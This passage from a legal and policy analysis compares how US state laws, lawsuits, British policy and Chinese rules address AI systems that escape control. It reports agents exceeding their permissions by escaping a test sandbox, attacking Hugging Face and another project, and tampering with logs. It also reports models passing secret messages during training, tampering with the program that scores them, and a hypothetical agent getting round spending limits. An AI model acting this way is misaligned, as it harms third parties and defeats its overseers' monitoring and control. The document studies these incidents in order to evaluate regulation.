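In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software, financial regulators oversee lending models, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Discrimination law covers hiring software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which said the company's software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The commission didn't need an AI law to bring the case, because rejecting applicants for their age is illegal whether a person or a program does it.

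A specialist agency can also adapt its rules to the technology. Software that keeps changing is a problem for any product regulator, because a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved medical device normally has to apply again. The FDA lets manufacturers describe future changes in the first application, and authorises them along with the device (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

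Suppose a company sells a program that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the program twice a year on scans from more hospitals. The company would test each new version on scans it never uses for training, and the new version would have to find at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one, with no more false alarms. If a version failed, the company would keep selling the old one. If the company wanted the program to look for tumours as well, it would have to apply again.

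Under a similar rule in the EU AI Act, changes that a provider planned at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA's version offers more protection than self-assessment because the agency reviews the plan.

The method depends on the maker knowing in advance what will change and what a correct result looks like, as the X-ray company does. The maker of a general office agent knows neither, because customers add new tools and choose new jobs for it. A change plan also couldn't cover an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

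### Harm outside every sector

No sector agency had jurisdiction over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both software firms and the agents were not driving a car or treating a patient. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED, in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, people would probably call it espionage and a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one. Ayres and Balkin found the same difficulty in other laws that depend on a state of mind.

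The Federal Trade Commission is the closest thing to a general regulator, and it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and they responded quickly to the break-in. On 4 August, a group of them sent OpenAI a letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August.

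Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said in a statement that OpenAI had managed a security test so badly that it let its "powerful tool" attack another company. Her coalition also called OpenAI's models "products". The officials used this language to hold a company responsible for agents that had escaped, although critics sometimes suggest that such language lets companies avoid responsibility for autonomous systems.

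Still, an attorney general usually acts after the harm has occurred. The FDA can reject X-ray software before any patient depends on it, but OpenAI did not need approval from any American agency to run its test.

### Britain's definition and its regulators

The British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, defined AI by its adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptive systems can develop abilities through training that their programmers didn't foresee. Autonomous systems make decisions that no person expressly intended or continuously controls. The white paper acknowledged that autonomy can make it hard to say who is responsible for an outcome.

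This definition comes close to describing loss of control, but the white paper left the problem to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services. They were to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. The government gave the principles no legal force at first. It planned a central team to look for risks that fell between regulators, but the team couldn't order companies to address them.

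In February 2024 the British government accepted that highly capable general-purpose models were a challenge for this approach and might eventually need binding rules. The Labour government elected that July promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models. It had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025, and Parliament doesn't appear to have passed one since.

As of late 2026, Britain's main source of expertise on frontier models is the AI Security Institute, which tests them in cooperation with their developers. It is a research body, not a regulator, so it can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. In a test the institute ran in July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project, which shows that governments, like companies, can lose control of a test.

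### California's law on frontier models

American states have also passed laws that apply to the most capable models, whatever people use them for. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, was the first such law. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

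These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one of three ways. A model could give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Or it could evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

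California's legislators thus put into binding law an idea that the EU left mostly to its voluntary Code of Practice. They used criminal law to measure how bad a model's conduct is, much as the Code does for lawlessness, without saying that a model can commit a crime.

Comparing the model with a human still raises some questions about intent, because murder and theft depend on what the person meant to do. Suppose a model moves $2 billion out of a pension fund to rent computers for its task. A clerk who made the same transfer by mistake wouldn't be committing theft. A court would probably have to imagine a clerk who understood what the transfer would do, which is close to the presumption that Ayres and Balkin recommend. It could do this without deciding whether the model understood anything. For cyberattacks and evasion of control, the law doesn't require a comparison with a human.

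SB 53 also requires the developer's plan to address risks from internal use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must review its safety measures before it uses a model extensively in-house. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

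The reporting duty is much narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of critical incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
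- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED concludes that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, partly because it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The break-in falls outside the first three categories, since it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. But the exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests, because it applies only to the fourth category and only to evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, and its agents also tried to tamper with logs, so California could argue that OpenAI had to report the incident. OpenAI could answer that the tampering didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the law gives little guidance on how to settle that.

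Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found other weaknesses before the summer's incidents. SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", so a company has some freedom to decide when review of internal use begins. The state receives summaries rather than test data, and has no independent way to check them. A model used in-house can also change daily between quarterly summaries. Kwon and Casper attribute these gaps to assumptions inherited from product law, especially that risk comes from outside use and that development ends before deployment. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

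The law's dependence on companies' own plans has already caused one dispute. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied. Such a dispute is largely about what the company promised, so a developer that promises less has fewer ways to violate the law.

### New York, Illinois and the White House

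New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is very similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers can already register. The comparison below also draws on Kwon and Casper.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
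| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Internal use | Quarterly summaries | Quarterly summaries |
| Register of developers | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

New York's deadline is more useful if other companies need to fix a vulnerability that an agent exploited. But the state's register lists companies, not the models they use in-house. Officials may therefore still depend on someone inside the company to report a problem, and California protects employees who do so.

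Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 but goes further on verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits start only in 2028. An auditor could check a company's quarterly summary against the underlying test results, which neither California nor New York has arranged for anyone to do. An auditor who sees only the documents a company selects may learn little, so the value of the audits will depend on access, as it did in METR's investigation at OpenAI.

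The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Like the state laws, the accord covers companies rather than uses of AI, but because it is voluntary, a company that breaks it doesn't thereby break the law.

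### Whether a chatbot is a product

People harmed by AI can also sue, and American law helps them if the AI counts as a product, because the seller of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. A 14-year-old boy had killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued Character Technologies and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the product claim, arguing that software isn't a tangible good.

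The judge allowed the suit against Google and Character.AI to proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it. Failing to check users' ages would be a defect in the app, but a cruel sentence written by the chatbot is harder to classify. The distinction may be easier to apply to agents. If an agent deletes someone's photographs, the complaint is about an action, which the agent's maker can't easily describe as an idea or expression.

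AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* presents the ruling as a sign that existing law can handle AI harms without new doctrines. It notes that a developer such as Google may also be liable as the maker of a component, which could matter when an agent runs on another company's model. But the ruling is weak support for such a broad conclusion, because the judge decided only that the case could continue, and at that stage a court has to accept the claimant's allegations. The law professor Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge couldn't consider what Google might have done to correct the problems its staff had raised. The parties then settled, so no jury or higher court reviewed the question.

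California's courts may take a different view. In March 2026 a jury there found in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court would not extend product liability to social media, so the claimants had to prove negligence.

A San Francisco court now faces similar arguments about ChatGPT. In February 2026 it coordinated twelve cases in which users or their families say the chatbot encouraged delusions or suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Lawyers for such claimants tend to claim both strict liability and negligence. The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) makes both claims about ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings, so it could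 survive a ruling that ChatGPT isn't a product.

OpenAI's defences in these cases focus on the user. It blamed one teenager's death on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both arguments depend on a person having acted between the chatbot's output and the harm, so they would not cover the agents' attack on Hugging Face, which nobody told them to carry out.

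### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that attack for public nuisance and unfair competition. Those claims didn't require him to argue that an experimental model was a product. The complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

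The claims available in California require different proof:

| Claim | What the claimant has to prove | Whether the AI's independence matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict product liability | A product had a defect that caused an injury | Very little, because the cause of the defect isn't the issue |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care and caused foreseeable harm | Possibly, if the company says nobody could have foreseen what the AI did |
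| Public nuisance | The company caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Unfair competition | The company did something unlawful or unfair, or was likely to deceive the public | Hardly at all for deception, which concerns what the company told people |

The nuisance claim will probably depend on foreseeability and on what OpenAI knew. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against former lead paint makers because they had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", but it also says OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". Both statements can be true, because California has to prove that OpenAI could foresee agents escaping and attacking someone, but probably not that it could foresee their route to Hugging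 Face.

OpenAI told Barmann's outlet and others that the suit seems to single it out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab". This point may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim the danger was unforeseeable.

If agents act independently, OpenAI might argue that they, rather than the company, caused the harm. American courts sometimes excuse a defendant when another person's independent and unforeseeable act intervenes. But a model isn't a person in law, and the exception wouldn't apply to conduct OpenAI should have expected. Bonta has rejected the argument in advance, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He only needs to show that OpenAI should have contained the agents,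 even if they acted independently.

The deception claim could matter beyond this case because it gives some legal force to voluntary promises. If a company falsely tells the public that it has hired an outside auditor under the White House accord, a state could sue it for deception.

California is seeking civil penalties and court orders to end the danger. An order could require OpenAI to keep its test agents off the internet and monitor them constantly, and the court wouldn't first have to decide whether anyone had placed the model on the market. This is an advantage over the EU's rules for unreleased models. But OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer, and if it can show that the danger has passed, it has a good argument that a court has little left to stop. An order would also bind only OpenAI, so other developers could keep testing as they do now.

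## How China's rules for AI services handle uncontrollable AI

Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend an AI service without going to court, whereas California has to persuade a court before it can change how OpenAI tests its agents. But China's main rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report from the business news site Caixin (财新网), notes that China still has no national AI law. Its narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI all regulate online services.

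### The 2023 Interim Measures

The most important of these rules are the Interim Measures of July 2023, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. According to the English translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company that sells access to its model through a programming interface also counts as a provider. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

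A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any popular chatbot. Companies normally wait for the filing to go through before they launch, so it works much like a licence.

The assessment mostly covers the model's answers. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published technical requirements for it that list 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", then discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer. In a general clause, TC260 asks providers to be cautious about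 AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it sets no test or pass mark for this.

After launch, the provider is responsible for what its service generates. If the provider finds illegal content, it must stop the model from generating such content, remove what was generated, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. Providers must also publish the service's intended users and uses, which resemble the "intended purpose" in EU law. Article 1, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, lists the rules' aims as healthy development, national security, the public interest and people's legitimate rights.

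These duties may cover only part of what the office agent did when it split the deposit. Its email in the managing director's name might count as false information, which the Measures prohibit. The seven payments are harder to bring under the Measures because a payment isn't content, and an agent could pass all the test questions and still make such payments.

### What a service trigger leaves out

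Article 2 also exempts companies, universities and other bodies from the Measures if they research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a model, has its engineers use it for six months to write code, and then tests how well it can hack. The model escapes the test environment and breaks into another company's servers. China's Cybersecurity Law and other general laws might apply to the break-in, but the Interim Measures impose no duties on the developer for this model at any stage.

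This exemption is clearer than the EU's and also wider. A European developer might lose the AI Act's exemption once its own staff start using a system, but the Measures exempt use as well as research. The triggers give different results in several cases:

| Case | EU AI Act | Interim Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company offers a chatbot to everyone | Covered | Covered |
| A bank builds a credit-scoring tool for its own staff | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Outside |
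| A developer uses an unreleased model to write the code for its products | Disputed | Outside |
| A model escapes from a test and has had no other use | Probably outside | Outside |
| A developer publishes a model for anyone to download | Covered | Unclear, because the developer may not be providing a service |

虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary by Zhang Ying on unreleased models, argues that the EU wrote its rules for a finished, static model. Developers now build most new models by further training existing ones, so a model still in development may already be able to do everything a released one can. Zhang expects future laws to treat a company that is training or testing a model as a "quasi-provider". These companies would have to monitor the model's reasoning, isolate the test network with two separate barriers and report security incidents. The commentary advises Chinese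 companies to adopt these practices before any law requires them. It doesn't mention that China's Interim Measures have the same gap, although they cover an escaped test model no better than the EU's AI Act does.

### Loss of control in the governance frameworks

Chinese policy documents discuss loss of control much more directly than the binding rules do. In September 2024 TC260 released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures. One of the risks it lists is that AI will become uncontrollable in the future. According to the official English text, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

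The reference to self-awareness is unusual, since neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's law mentions consciousness. But none of the Chinese framework's remedies requires anyone to find out whether a system is self-aware. For example, it recommends that critical sectors have emergency controls for AI and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. It also suggests registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, and requiring safety measures from design and testing through to maintenance, which would cover a model long before the public could use it.

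The second version came out on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it kept the structure of the first and added a finer classification of risks and principles for grading them. Uncontrollable AI was one future risk in a long list in the first version, but the second made preventing loss of control part of a new governance principle, China Daily reports. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" because the main aim was now to keep the technology under human control.

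The fullest account in English is *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, by Sheehan and Singer (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It notes that a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control. The appendix says that people should have a control system at critical stages so that they "retain the final decision-making authority", and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. This is closer to an engineering requirement than anything in the first version, but it doesn't specify who would give the stop command, how fast the system would have to stop or what should happen if it evaded the command.

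The grading scheme, which could matter as much as the button, ranks AI systems by their level of intelligence, type of application and scale of use. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk list, a grade that combined all three could classify a highly capable office agent as risky even if its provider sold it only for harmless purposes.

Neither version of the framework is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a plan for the necessary standards four months after the first framework, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework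 to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy through the framework's annual updates, while TC260 supplies the technical expertise.

The labelling standards are weak evidence about whether the circuit breakers will become mandatory, though. Labels help the state control information, and Sheehan and Singer describe controlling politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. A mandatory standard on shutting down agents would show that loss of control had become a similar priority.

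### Rules on agents in 2026

In November 2026 China adopted rules for the AI agents that come installed on new phones. *手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026), an explainer from the People's Daily website (人民网), describes agents that answer messages, order takeaways and book flights for the phone's owner. To do this, they have to operate other companies' apps.

On 6 November, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a notice covering phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices with a preinstalled agent, according to 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Manufacturers already need the ministry's approval before a phone may connect to Chinese networks. The notice adds a risk assessment and calls for tighter management of the agent's permissions, communications, security and execution of tasks. China usually regulates AI as a service,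 but its most concrete rule on agents applies to a physical product and relies on a check before sale.

The notice also requires a manufacturer that wants to upgrade agents on phones already in use to write an upgrade plan, have experts evaluate it and consult on it before offering the upgrade to users. The FDA's change plans cover only changes the maker can predict, whereas the Chinese procedure requires a review of each upgrade when it comes. That should work better for a product whose next version nobody can describe yet, but it wouldn't catch behaviour that drifts between upgrades.

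Under another provision of the Chinese notice, app developers are to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. If a payment company refused, an agent would have no authorised way to make payments through that company's app. The notice therefore lets developers decide on access before anything goes wrong, whereas the EU AI Act gives them no defined role when agents use their apps as tools. A declaration only works if the phone enforces it, because an agent that can read the screen and tap buttons might be able to use the app anyway.

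Zhou's report doesn't mention any requirement for the owner to confirm actions or for a way to stop the agent. The heading "execution of tasks" is broad enough to include both, and the ministry could add them to the tests that devices must pass. For now, China's clearest wording on shutdown is in the non-binding framework. The notice covers only agents that come installed on telecoms devices, so it doesn't apply to a coding agent in a data centre.

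Agents that run online could fall under a broader set of rules. On 3 July the CAC published a draft revision of its general rules on internet information services, which date from 2000. According to *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, anyone providing such a service in China would need approval from the telecoms authorities. Services able to influence opinion or mobilise people would need a security assessment, and companies that seriously broke the law could be banned from the business. Wang Limei, a law professor quoted in the report, counts agents among the services that would need approval. The draft mainly targets fake accounts, rumours and online abuse, so an agent would probably need approval for the same reason as a social network.

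Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and a government research academy, launched a self-regulatory pact at a conference in Wuzhen in November, as 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports. The pact covers how AI agents establish trust and connect to one another. An agreement among the companies makes sense because no single provider controls what happens between their agents, but a company that ignored the pact would not be breaking the law.

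### The planning agency and *Qiushi*

On 3 November, three days before the notice on phones, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it would speed up AI legislation. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head there, promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an enthusiastic report from the news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities themselves. Wang also promised companies transition periods, guidance to make compliance easier, and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can try out products under relaxed rules.

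东方财富网's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026) reports Wang's remark that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year, and that a Chinese model had helped to deal with one of them. Wang concluded that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone.

A "whole life cycle" would normally include training and testing, so these standards could close the gap for the developer in Hangzhou, but they could also turn out to be more advice. The government's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on a comprehensive law. The legislature's own plan, as quoted in the legal affairs newspaper 法治日报 (*把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, 2026), calls only for officials to research and draft one, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allow. The experts interviewed for that article wanted the law to prioritize encouraging innovation.

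The strongest warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青, 2026), an essay on the global governance of AI, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, one of the two Carnegie researchers, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post says that some may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing AI development. It adds that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

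Sheehan's claim about the journal's standing seems well founded, but the essay is less informative as a guide to future law. The warning takes up one sentence in a long argument about deepfakes, attacks on power grids, the gap between rich and poor countries, and export controls, and 青's main answer is international cooperation. Another passage, more relevant to product safety, says that advanced agents already show signs of continuing to evolve by themselves, so traditional technical assessments can't easily predict what they will be able to do. If that is right, security assessments before launch aren't enough in either China or Europe.

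The journal's website had made a related point in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for AI that may get out of control?"), 钟 (2026) argues that even if every sentence an AI produced were safe, the result of its actions might not be, because an agent can combine thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. 钟 calls agents a new form of AI "products and services" and wants clear limits on what they may decide and do, along with records of their actions. 钟 also says that AI has no malice of its own and was only trying to finish its task. The article therefore describes agents both as pursuing goals and as commercial products, without relying on a theory of machine minds.

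### Stopping a service and seeing into a laboratory

Service rules are good at stopping a deployment. Suppose the office agent runs on its provider's servers, has a million Chinese customers and starts getting round spending limits everywhere. Under the Interim Measures, the authorities can order the provider to correct the problem, and to suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. A suspension cuts off all the customers at once. Lawmakers designed this power mainly for banned content, but a suspension has the same effect whatever the reason for it. The authorities already know who the provider is, because it had to file its algorithm, and they can demand an explanation of its training data and methods.

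But suspending a service only ends the public's access. The provider could keep running the same model for its own engineers, and the Measures would no longer apply once the public could not use it. A suspension would remove a danger that came from the model's access to customers' bank accounts and tools, but a model that was trying to evade its operators would still be on their computers.

Models that people can download also limit what these rules can do. Phoenix cites a study by MIT and Hugging Face which found that Chinese open models made up 17.1% of downloads worldwide over the past year, ahead of American ones at 15.8%. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 600 million times, and developers have built more than 170,000 other models from them. An order to suspend Alibaba's chatbot would not affect any of those copies. The second governance framework recognises that flaws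 in an open model can spread to models built on it, but its countermeasure is to strengthen assessment of the problem, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

China's rules are weakest inside the laboratory, where the incidents of 2026 began. A test of 2,000 questions measures what a model says to the public and was not designed to detect whether agents exchange secret messages during training or tamper with the program that scores them. This gap may soon matter more, since jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Much of what could go wrong with such a model would happen before the company had a service to assess.

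Chinese officials may be able to find out more than the Measures suggest, since few companies would refuse them a visit. But an informal visit helps only if officials know there is something to look for. Zhang writes that outside experts found OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communication between models in May and June and let the training continue. A regulator could have learned of this only from the company or someone inside it. The planning agency has promised that developers will have to disclose risks and incidents. This would help, provided the eventual law applies to a model before the public can use it.
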